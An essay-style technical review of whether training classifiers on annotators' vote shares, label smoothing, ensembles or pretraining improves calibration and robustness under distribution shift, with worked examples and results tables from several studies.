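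## The view that annotators' disagreement is the right training target

When people disagree about a comment for good reasons, their disagreement is part of what a classifier should learn. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that the ground truth for such data is the vote shares, meaning the proportion of annotators who chose each label, and that taking the majority vote destroys information. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) likewise treats each annotation as the annotator's opinion. The case for training on vote shares is strong when the new data resemble the training data. The main evidence that this training also helps under distribution shift comes from a study of photographs.

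### The argument from cross-entropy

For one comment, let p be the shares of people who would choose each class, and q the classifier's output. The cross-entropy loss is the sum of two parts:

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ + Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

The cross-entropy loss is the sum of two parts, where p is the distribution of annotators' votes and q is the classifier's output. The first part is the entropy of the votes, which no classifier can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest at q = p. For a comment that 60% of annotators labeled toxic and 40% did not, the entropy is 0.67, and an output of 0.99 for toxic adds a divergence of 1.18.

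A majority vote replaces p with (1, 0), so the loss is lowest at q = (1, 0). The network learns to predict that everyone would call the comment toxic, when two people in five would not. A larger network or longer training only brings the output closer to the wrong target. Tao and colleagues make the same point about calibration, noting that cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, but that with majority labels the wrong distribution minimizes it.

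Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculated the size of the error for logistic regression with Gaussian features. In their basic model, m people label each item independently, and each calls it toxic with probability σ(w*·x). Given enough items, a classifier fitted to all the individual votes recovers w*, while one fitted to majority votes gets the direction of w* right but makes the weight vector too long, by a factor that grows roughly with √m.

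A classifier trained on majority labels learns the probability of a majority verdict. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the logit for one person's verdict is 0.41. The logit for the majority verdict is 0.77 with five annotators and about 3.5 with a hundred. Collecting more votes per item and then reducing them to a majority label therefore makes the classifier more overconfident about what a single person would say.

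Individual votes also give a more precise decision boundary. Quadrupling the number of labellers cuts the variance of the boundary's direction to about a quarter with individual votes, but only to about half with majority votes. This advantage depends on the model having the right form. If it doesn't, for example because some labellers are more consistent than others, extra individual votes stop improving the direction, while majority votes keep improving it at their slower rate. The theory also assumes that all labellers share the same underlying boundary. That may hold when they label blurry photographs, but not when they have different ideas of what counts as toxic.

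### Why the direction of the divergence matters

If p is the distribution of annotators' labels and q is the classifier's prediction, KL(p‖q) weights each class by the share of annotators who chose it, so it grows without limit as the classifier's probability for any of those classes approaches zero. KL(q‖p) weights each class by the classifier's own probability, so it can stay small even when the classifier ignores a class that some annotators chose. For example, if annotators split 60%, 30% and 10% over three classes and the classifier puts all its probability on the first, KL(p‖q) is infinite, but KL(q‖p) is only log(1/0.6), or about 0.51.

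Singh and colleagues state that KL(q‖p) is lowest in this example when the classifier puts all its probability on the first class. This is wrong because KL(q‖p) reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. If the network can match the vote shares on every item, KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) have the same optimum.

Minimising KL(p‖q) and minimising KL(q‖p), where p is the annotators' vote share and q is the network's probability, give different results when the network can't match the vote shares exactly. For example, if 90% of people call one comment toxic and 30% call another toxic, a network that can't tell the comments apart has to give both the same probability. Minimising KL(p‖q) over the pair gives 0.6, the average of the two shares, so the network is calibrated on the pair. Minimising KL(q‖p) gives 0.66. Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to KL(p‖q), so a developer only has to replace the hard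 labels with vote shares.

### Photographs with fifty labels each

The claim that human disagreement improves robustness goes back to Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid 2,571 online workers to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. The photographs are 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognise, and about 30% of them account for most of the disagreement.

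Since only the test images had votes, the researchers trained on these and used the 50,000 ordinary training images for testing. They trained eight convolutional architectures on either the vote shares or the original hard labels, with ten runs of 9,000 images each. They also tested the networks on datasets increasingly unlike the training images. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs chosen to match the original ones. CINIC-10 adds 210,000 ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ImageNet-Far, the most distant, includes ibexes and gazelles under deer, and zebras under horses.

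Networks trained on vote shares had higher accuracy and lower log-loss for every architecture on every test set. These are the averages for the nearest and most distant sets:

| Test set | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Log-loss, hard labels | Log-loss, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The accuracy gain from training on vote shares doubles in percentage points as the test data move further from the training data, a pattern Peterson and colleagues emphasise. But the share of errors removed falls from about 6% on CIFAR-10 to only 4% on ImageNet-Far, so it is more accurate to say that the gain persisted under the shift than that it grew.

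The improvement in log-loss is much larger. On ImageNet-Far, the hard-label networks did worse than the 2.3 a classifier would score by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, while the vote-share networks did better. Lower confidence in wrong answers probably explains most of the improvement. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the vote-share networks were much less confident than the hard-label ones when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. That should help to rank doubtful cases, although the researchers didn't measure ranking on the shifted sets.

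The accuracy gains come from networks trained from scratch on only 9,000 images. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each network on the 50,000 ordinary images and then fine-tuned it on the images with votes. Accuracy was high with either kind of label, so they compared log-loss. On one version of CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning on vote shares instead of hard labels lowered log-loss from 0.51 to 0.40 for DenseNet, but only from 0.35 to 0.34 for ResNeXt. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, log-loss rose slightly for both. The experiment also included mixup and other softer targets, to check whether the human votes themselves mattered.

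Peterson and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a mistake. The simpler attack changes every pixel once, in the direction that raises the loss. Under this attack, average accuracy was about 21% for the networks fine-tuned on hard labels and 25% for those fine-tuned on vote shares, with improvements in five of the eight architectures. Average log-loss was about half as high with vote shares (2.8 versus 5.7), because those networks were less confident in their mistakes. A stronger attack, which repeats such steps, reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with vote shares, so training on votes gave almost no protection against it.

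### Politeness, inference and rating scales

Singh and colleagues tested the view on more subjective material. They used the 3,113 sentence pairs of ChaosNLI and 3,700 texts from POPQUORN, a politeness dataset with five classes and an average of 6.7 annotators per text. They also picked 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H to cover the full range from agreement to disagreement. They trained small classifiers on the features of large pretrained networks, which they left unchanged, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds:

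| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Rise in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 119% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 40% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human votes on all three datasets but raised accuracy only on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues report an average fall of 32% in KL divergence, but their results show a fall of that size only on the image dataset. The falls were 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on POPQUORN, so the average is about 20%.

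Entropy correlation measures whether the classifier is more uncertain about items on which people disagree more. The 119% rise on ChaosNLI was from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak. At 0.28, the classifier's entropy accounts for about 8% of the variation in the annotators' entropy, too little for a soft-label classifier to reliably predict which sentence pairs people will dispute.

Comparing the classifiers by KL divergence favours soft labels, because training on soft labels minimises the same quantity. The hard-label classifiers also had no post-hoc calibration, so part of the difference may be overconfidence that temperature scaling would have removed. Freezing the pretrained features isolates the effect of the labels, but it does not test whether training a whole network on soft labels would produce better features.

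Many subjective datasets contain Likert ratings, where people choose a point on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5. Developers often average these ratings or turn them into a yes-or-no label. If half the raters give a comment 1 and half give it 5, its average is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes training on the full distribution of ratings instead, which keeps both the disagreement and the order of the scale. Across several subjective tasks, models trained this way matched human judgements more closely and were better calibrated than models trained on aggregated ratings, with similar or better predictive performance. They also needed much less post-hoc calibration. This suggests that the labels cause part of the miscalibration that developers usually try to fix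 after training.

### When the soft labels are wrong

Soft labels can contain errors, especially when they come from one person's stated confidence. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) investigated how much these errors matter for tabular data, where each item is a row of features such as age and laboratory results. Many standard classifiers for such data accept only hard labels, so the simplest way to train them on soft labels is to copy each row once per class and weight the copies. A row with a 60/40 label becomes a positive example with weight 0.6 and a negative one with weight 0.4.

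The researchers fitted a model to each of 17 real datasets and treated its predictions as the truth. They then hid some of the features, so that the remaining ones no longer determined the answer, and estimated the probability of each class from what was left to get accurate soft labels. They distorted these labels in six ways, four of which imitate known errors in human judgement, such as overstating every probability or pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1.

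With accurate soft labels, the best soft-label ensembles beat the best hard-label ones for three of four types of classifier, and the fourth showed no clear difference. Soft-label ensembles also separated the classes best under all four types of human error. Under random noise, hard-label ensembles did as well or slightly better when the original labels were already close to certain and the noise was strong.

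Whether soft labels help also depends on the amount of data. In a simpler simulation, de Vries and Thierens added noise to the soft labels but not to the hard labels. The soft labels gave better estimates with up to about 50 examples, and the hard labels gave better estimates beyond that. With enough examples, hard labels on similar items show the same uncertainty that a soft label records directly.

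They also used 717 urine cultures for which medical experts had recorded whether the patient had an infection and how sure they were. The best soft-label and hard-label methods predicted the diagnosis about equally well, but the soft-label methods matched the experts' confidence much better. As in Singh and colleagues' experiments, soft labels most clearly improved the predicted probabilities.

### From the right target to robustness

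The cross-entropy argument applies to the inputs in the training data. Under covariate shift, the correct vote shares remain the same function of the input, so a network that had learned the whole function would still be correct. But the training loss constrains the network only where there are examples. Two networks can match the votes equally well on news comments and predict completely different vote shares for game chat.

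Peterson and colleagues argue that votes help here because they show which classes resemble each other. If a fifth of people mistake a photograph of a deer for a horse, the network can learn from their votes that the two animals share visible features. A hard label omits this information, which might help the network with a gazelle, an animal it has never seen. The mechanism is plausible, but the cross-entropy argument doesn't guarantee it. If the labelling rule changes, the old vote shares are the wrong target, however well the network has learned them.

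Peterson and colleagues ran the only experiments described here that measure performance on shifted data. Singh and colleagues report "improved robustness", by which they mean that soft-label classifiers can train for longer before they overfit. Their test items come from the same datasets as their training items, and so do those of de Vries and Thierens. The Likert study's main findings are about calibration and agreement with human judgements, not shift.

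Classifying the photographs is also a poor substitute for a subjective task. Each photograph shows an object that belongs to a definite class, and people disagree mainly because the image is small or unclear. Sharper images would resolve most of these disagreements, but people can understand a rude joke and still disagree about whether it is toxic. Testing whether training on votes helps with toxicity or politeness under shift therefore requires new texts and new annotators.

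### Small and unrepresentative pools

The share of annotators who chose each label is the right training target only if the annotators represent the people whose judgement matters. Otherwise the shares are biased, and more votes from the same pool won't fix that. Shares from only a handful of annotators are also noisy.

Noise is the easier problem because cross-entropy is linear in the target, so votes drawn at random from the right population give the correct loss on average. This is why Tao and colleagues could fit a temperature with one vote per item. A whole network has far more parameters and can memorise the random errors in each small set of votes, so it needs either more votes or enough similar comments for the errors to average out. Singh and colleagues still found a benefit with 6.7 annotators per text.

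Annotators can also supply more information than a single vote. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked one to six annotators per text how confident they were in their labels, and used the answers to build soft labels. Someone who is 70% sure of a label contributes 0.7 to it and spreads 0.3 over the alternatives. For tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the researchers also adjusted each annotator's confidence by how often the others agreed with that person. Compared with hard labels that used the same confidence ratings, this raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 73.1 to 75.2 and halved ECE from 0.198 to 0.099. On a second dataset, soft labels also halved ECE, but so did ordinary label smoothing. Both test sets contained only texts with a fairly certain label, so the results don't show how well the method predicts real differences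 of opinion.

A biased pool of annotators needs a different remedy. Suppose 30% of group A and 70% of group B would call a comment toxic. If the annotators are 80% A and 20% B, the expected share of toxic votes is 38%, but in a population with equal numbers of each it would be 50%. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) gives more weight to underrepresented groups, a standard method in opinion surveys. In this example, including each B vote four times would raise the share to 50%. The paper found that models of offensive language did worse when trained on unrepresentative pools, and that copying annotations in this way could improve calibration without collecting new ones. The effect on hate speech was harder to assess because examples were rare.

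Weighting works only for recorded characteristics, and it can't restore the views of a group with no annotators. Someone also has to decide which population the weights should represent, such as the users of a site, the people a comment targets or the general public. Majority voting doesn't avoid any of these problems. In the example, a majority vote from a large pool with the wrong mix would label the comment "not toxic". This moves the target from 0.38 to 0, further from the correct 0.50, and removes the votes that a developer would need to correct it.

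## The view that robustness comes from pretraining, ensembles and data

Sceptics of calibration training argue that it mostly lowers a classifier's confidence and does little to improve its answers. They think a classifier handles unfamiliar data well when it has been pretrained on a large dataset, trained on varied examples, or combined with other networks by averaging their predictions. For images, the evidence largely supports them. Calibration training can give better confidence estimates, but this advantage usually disappears once the classifiers being compared are calibrated after training.

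### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether good calibration on familiar data carries over to shifted data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. One method, the deep ensemble, averaged the probabilities from ten networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Another, dropout, switched off random parts of a single network and averaged the predictions of many such versions.

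These are the ECE values over all the distorted test sets. A quarter of the sets had an ECE above the upper quartile:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

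Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images and mild distortions, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortions got stronger. Every method got worse with stronger shift, but the ensembles got worse most slowly and had the highest accuracy on distorted images. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the gain.

The results were less uniform outside these two photo collections. On shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method beat the ensembles. In predicting ad clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction at all, and the ensemble's median ECE (0.100) was no better than a single network's (0.097). The only experiment on text used a small network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics. Its "shifted" posts came from ten other topics, so they were semantic out-of-distribution inputs. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about them, but this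 doesn't show how well it would classify new texts about the original topics.

### What averaging does

Suppose three networks give the harmless message "nice kill" toxic probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.20. Their average is 0.70, so the ensemble still gets the message wrong, but with less confidence than two of its members. The members' Brier scores average 1.22 and the ensemble's is 0.97. The difference of 0.25 is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over both classes. This holds for every input:

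Brier score of the ensemble = average Brier score of the members − variance among the members.

An ensemble is never worse by this measure than its average member, and it gains most where the members disagree. If all three networks had learned the same shortcut and given "nice kill" probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, averaging them would have changed almost nothing.

Many researchers thought that ensembles help under shift because their members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. The members did disagree more on shifted images, but each member was also more uncertain about those images. On familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty per member, the members disagreed by nearly the same amount. The ensembles also performed under shift as a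 single network with the same performance on familiar images would be expected to. On CIFAR-10, one wider network matched the Brier score of an ensemble of four smaller ones and improved on largely the same images.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues had also tried wider networks, with twice as many filters, and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion. This is compatible with the finding of Abe and colleagues if extra size helps only when it makes the network more accurate. The wider networks were no more accurate on those distorted images, while the larger network that Abe and colleagues tested was about as accurate as the ensemble. An ensemble therefore seems to be a convenient way to build a better classifier, but it doesn't seem to give special protection against shift.

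The same doubt applies to detecting inputs that belong to none of the training classes. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) finds that, for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, greater disagreement among ensemble members does not reliably indicate such inputs. Ensembles still detect them better than single networks do, which the paper attributes to members making different detection errors that partly cancel out.

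Ensembles can also be confidently wrong. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) trained ensembles on artificial two-class data made up of points on a plane. Most training points lay within about 30 units of the centre, and the ensembles were well calibrated there. At distances of 700 to 1,000 units, they gave class 2 a probability of about 1, and disagreement among their members was almost always near zero. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions return to a neutral default where data are lacking, stayed near 0.5.

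The ensemble was right on one of the two datasets, because the formula that generated the data makes class 2 almost certain at those distances. On the other, the formula makes class 1 almost certain, so the ensemble was highly confident in the wrong class. This fits the theorem about ReLU networks: if every member's confidence approaches 1 far from the data and the members predict the same class, the average approaches 1 too. The experiment has little bearing on text classifiers, but it shows that agreement between networks is not evidence that they are right.

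### Five losses on eight tasks

Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to the shifts that occur in use. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore used eight tasks with natural shifts. Four were medical: mammograms from new scanners, chest X-rays from a different collection, retinal photographs from other countries and tissue slides with different staining. The others were wildlife photographs from new places, two sets of photographs showing new subtypes of the training classes, and drawings and paintings of objects that the networks had been trained to recognise in photographs.

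The researchers trained 420 models, 240 of them from random weights, covering six network designs, five losses and eight tasks. The other 180 started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The losses were cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, and the last two combined. The researchers kept the strength of each loss the same for all tasks, since a practitioner could not tune it on data that had not arrived yet. They combined each loss with ten post-hoc calibration methods.

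For models trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best uncorrected probabilities under shift. It had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with unfamiliar subtypes, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method alone did as well consistently.

Both parts of the combined loss limit confidence. With two classes and the settings in this study, the combined loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.963, compared with 0.975 for label smoothing alone. This limit helps on shifted images, where networks tend to be overconfident, but it can make networks underconfident on familiar images.

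The losses did not differ consistently in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class, on either familiar or shifted images. The combined loss improved the match between confidence and accuracy under shift and left accuracy about the same. The study did not separately measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors.

After post-hoc calibration, even the improvement in confidence disappeared, and no loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy. One would expect this if the losses mainly change the overall size of the logits. A network trained with the combined loss has smaller logits, so it gets a lower temperature, and its rescaled outputs are similar to those of the other networks. If it is underconfident on familiar images, the fitted temperature can even be below 1. That also raises its confidence on shifted images, where lower confidence had helped.

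The study does not test the theorem that calibration in every training domain brings invariance, because none of the five losses used separate domains.

### Calibrating with unrelated images

The most effective correction for single models was to add unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, which belong to none of the classes in any task, and gave each one a target probability of 1/C for each of the C classes. They added about one texture image for every ten ordinary calibration images and fitted the temperature on the combined set.

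Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 3 on every image and classifies 950 of 1,000 calibration images correctly. The best temperature is 1.02, which gives a confidence of 0.95. Adding 100 texture images, on which the gap is also 3 but the target is 0.5, lowers the average target for the predicted class to 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, and raises the best temperature to 1.30. If accuracy on shifted images is 85%, the network's overconfidence on them falls from 10 points to 6, but it becomes underconfident by 4 points on familiar images.

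The experiments showed the same trade-off. The texture images improved calibration under shift for single models on all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like them, but raised ECE on familiar images on several tasks. The gain hardly depended on the calibration method. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data and sets a separate temperature for each image.

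For ensembles of three models, the texture images often made calibration worse, both under shift and on familiar images, probably because averaging already lowers confidence. The ensemble's confidence on an input can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower when they disagree about the class. If every member is calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its members are on average, so it is underconfident on familiar data. Its accuracy can then fall somewhat under shift before it becomes overconfident. The texture images lower confidence further, which can be too much.

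The order of temperature scaling and averaging matters for the same reason. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging preserves the ensemble's underconfidence, and this gave the best calibration under shift. Fitting one temperature to the averaged output removes that underconfidence, which gave better calibration on familiar images but worse on shifted ones.

In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) give another reason to calibrate the members first. They combine a standard network with one built for robustness. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.70, and the other gives the wrong class 0.99. The average favours the wrong class. If calibration lowers the second network's confidence to 0.60, the average favours the correct class, with a probability of 0.55. Temperature scaling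 can therefore change the class an ensemble predicts, although it never does so for a single network. The method can still fail if one network becomes much more overconfident than the other under shift, which Kumar and colleagues observed on a real dataset.

### Pretrained models

In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of the calibration method. The difference was clearest in the Brier score, partly because the fine-tuned models were also more accurate. Model size does not explain the difference, since larger models tended to be worse calibrated among those trained from scratch, and a network of the same design did better when it started from pretrained weights. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with a temperature fitted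 to each member.

Classifiers are usually overconfident, but some pretrained models are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin) and found that the recent models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the less accurate ViT (81.8%) had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT.

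The models' ranking by expected calibration error (ECE) changed under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The recent models' ECE also fell under stronger artificial distortions, as did their accuracy.

This improvement comes partly from two errors offsetting each other. ConvNeXt's average confidence on familiar images must be about nine points below its accuracy, so when accuracy drops more than confidence, the gap between them shrinks. A falling ECE therefore doesn't show that the model recognises unfamiliar images. For the same reason, correcting a model's confidence on familiar data can worsen its calibration on distorted images. At the two strongest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared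 with no scaling.

Hekler and colleagues suspect that extensive pretraining on similar images is the main cause of this behaviour, but their comparison can't isolate its effect. ViT, one of the older models, was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The recent models also differ in design and regularisation, and regularisation can include label smoothing and mixup, so calibration training may be part of the cause. The pattern also didn't hold for medical images. After the models were fine-tuned on skin photographs, distorting the images raised ECE along with the error rate in all of them, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

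The choice of pretraining data also matters. CLIP models learn to match images with text from the web and can then classify photographs without further training. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 of them with 127 ordinary ImageNet models. The CLIP models were not always better calibrated, and those trained on an 80-million-image subset of one web collection were notably worse. But after temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet images, CLIP models were better calibrated than the others, including under shift. Fine-tuning them on ImageNet raised both accuracy and calibration error.

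### Does good calibration go with robustness?

If calibration and robustness had a common cause, models that were good at one should tend to be good at the other. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for such links among 326 publicly available image models. They did not find several accepted correlations. Models that resisted adversarial attacks better were not significantly better on distorted images or in new visual styles such as sketches, and they were not better calibrated. Calibration error on ordinary images did not correlate significantly with most other qualities, including robustness to distortion.

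Vision-language models such as CLIP are the clearest counterexample to the idea that robust accuracy and good calibration go together. On images in new visual styles, they kept an average of 100% of their ordinary accuracy, compared with 56% for standard models of similar design. But their calibration error on ordinary images was almost eight times as high (0.0337 against 0.0044, on a scale that combines two measures). They were also less accurate on ordinary images, at 74% against 81%, because they classified without training on ImageNet labels.

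Models trained on the larger version of ImageNet had a little over half the calibration error of similar models trained on the standard version. With the larger version, the share of their accuracy that transformers kept on images in new visual styles rose from 61% to 69%, but for convolutional networks it stayed at 60%. The models' developers also made many other choices, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one factor.

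### New kinds of a known class

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) studied a shift in which a classifier has to recognise new subtypes of a class it knows. This shift is less visible than image distortion. For example, a network that has learned "dog" from some breeds is shown breeds that were missing from its training data. The correct answer is still "dog", so the input is not semantically out-of-distribution.

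They trained five network designs from scratch on four image collections (only the two smallest designs on one of them). These are the results for a 50-layer ResNet on three sets from two of the collections and on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. The last column shows ECE on unseen subtypes after temperature scaling on seen ones:

| Test set | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen | ECE, unseen, rescaled |
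|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 classes | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5% → 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Living things, 17 classes | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5% → 27.6% | 19.6% |
| Objects, 26 classes | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4% → 26.5% | 18.7% |
| iNaturalist, 25 classes | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3% → 19.3% | 8.3% |

Across all the designs, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist and by 29 to 40 points elsewhere, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. To check whether confidence always falls this little when accuracy drops, the researchers distorted images of seen subtypes until the network lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes. Distortion lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes.

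Temperature scaling removed between 18% and 57% of the ECE on unseen subtypes, but they remained much worse calibrated than seen ones. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes themselves closed most of the gap, but fitting it requires labelled examples of them. Ranking also got worse. The AUROC for errors fell by 0.05 on iNaturalist and by 0.15 to 0.18 elsewhere, and rescaling can do little to repair this. Confidence was also poor at detecting unseen subtypes, since a threshold that flagged 5% of images from seen subtypes caught only 6% to 16% of those from unseen ones.

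More varied training data reduced the problem. Predictions for dogs, which had 117 subtypes in the training data, stayed calibrated on new breeds, while predictions for classes with few subtypes became the most overconfident. In a controlled test, spreading the same number of images per class over four subtypes instead of one reduced the difference in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes from 31 points to 23.

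Pretraining helped less than the sceptics might expect. On the 25 ImageNet classes, starting from pretrained features cut the difference in ECE from 19.2 points to 12.8, because confidence fell further on unseen subtypes. Accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as without pretraining. So in this experiment, pretraining improved confidence but did not make accuracy more robust, which is the same limitation the sceptics criticise in calibration losses.

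Su and colleagues did not test language models, but a toxicity classifier could plausibly have the same problem with a new kind of insult that is still toxic and contains only familiar words.

### Replies from the other side

Defenders of calibration training can point out that post-hoc calibration needs labelled data. A small organisation that downloads a finished toxicity classifier may have no labelled comments, so it depends on the raw probabilities, which are affected by the developer's choice of loss. In the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, the raw probabilities from the combined loss did not differ significantly in ECE under shift from those of models calibrated with texture images. The combined loss also gave the best raw probabilities under shift for fine-tuned foundation models on six of the eight tasks, and it improved the raw calibration of ensembles on all eight. Calibration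 training can therefore improve on pretraining and ensembles alone when nobody calibrates the model afterwards.

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much storage as a single network and about ten times as much computation for every prediction, while label smoothing and entropy regularisation add almost no storage or computation.

The sceptics' evidence is also weakest for labels that annotators disagree on. Nearly all of it comes from images, and the studies score each model against a single correct class per image. Some of the medical tasks involve judgement, such as grading the density of breast tissue, but the studies still count only one grade as correct. The five losses in the largest comparison failed to raise accuracy, but none of them used annotators' votes, so the result doesn't show that training on vote shares would fail too.

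Ensembles can't replace individual people's votes. Their members disagree because they started from different random weights, and this need not reflect disagreement between people. If they all learned from majority votes, they share the same overconfidence about what a single person would say, and averaging doesn't remove it. Developers need individual votes to remove it, whether they use them to train the networks or only to calibrate the finished ensemble.

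## Whether the gain comes from human disagreement or from any softer target

Training on any softer target lowers a network's confidence, so much of the improvement from training on vote shares is possible without collecting votes. Votes also show which items people disagree about, which uniform smoothing can't do. The apparent size of each contribution depends on the measure a researcher chooses.

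The benefit of training on vote shares has three possible explanations. The network may learn from the votes which items are ambiguous and which classes people confuse. The votes may act as a generic regulariser that stops the logits from growing. Or collecting new votes may correct wrong labels, since the majority vote of several new annotators can differ from a dataset's original label.

If the gain comes from the information in human disagreement, training on vote shares should beat label smoothing at every smoothing strength, especially at showing which items people dispute. If it comes from regularisation alone, well-tuned label smoothing should do as well without the cost of collecting votes. If it comes from corrected labels, a network trained on hard labels from the new majority vote should match one trained on the vote shares.

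### Smoothing against a hundred votes

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (May 2026), Guneet Kohli compared vote shares with five strengths of smoothing on ChaosNLI, with its 100 votes per sentence pair. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model that had already learned the task from hard labels, on 2,179 pairs and tested it on 467. All versions used the same majority labels, so corrected labels can't explain any difference between them. These are averages over five random seeds, where ε is the strength of smoothing, ECE uses majority labels, and the last three columns use the human votes:

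| Training target | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 76.9% | 0.036 | 0.118 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.05 | 76.5% | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 76.2% | 0.049 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.2 | 76.4% | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.3 | 77.4% | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
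| Smoothed, ε = 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.103 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Vote shares | 77.8% | 0.098 | 0.079 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Label smoothing at its best strength achieved 57% of the improvement in KL divergence that training on vote shares did, and 59% of the improvement in Brier score, but almost none of the improvement in entropy correlation. The network's entropy explained about 24% of the variation in the annotators' entropy when trained on hard labels and 41% when trained on vote shares. No amount of smoothing raised it above 24%.

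The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. ECE was worse with vote shares than with hard labels, as expected from Baan and colleagues' criticism of majority-label ECE.

Rescaling did not close the gap either. After Kohli fitted temperatures to human votes, the best smoothed network had a KL divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494, against 0.127 and 0.654 for vote shares. Kohli fitted the hard-label network's temperature to majority labels instead. Fitting it to votes would probably have brought that network closer on KL divergence.

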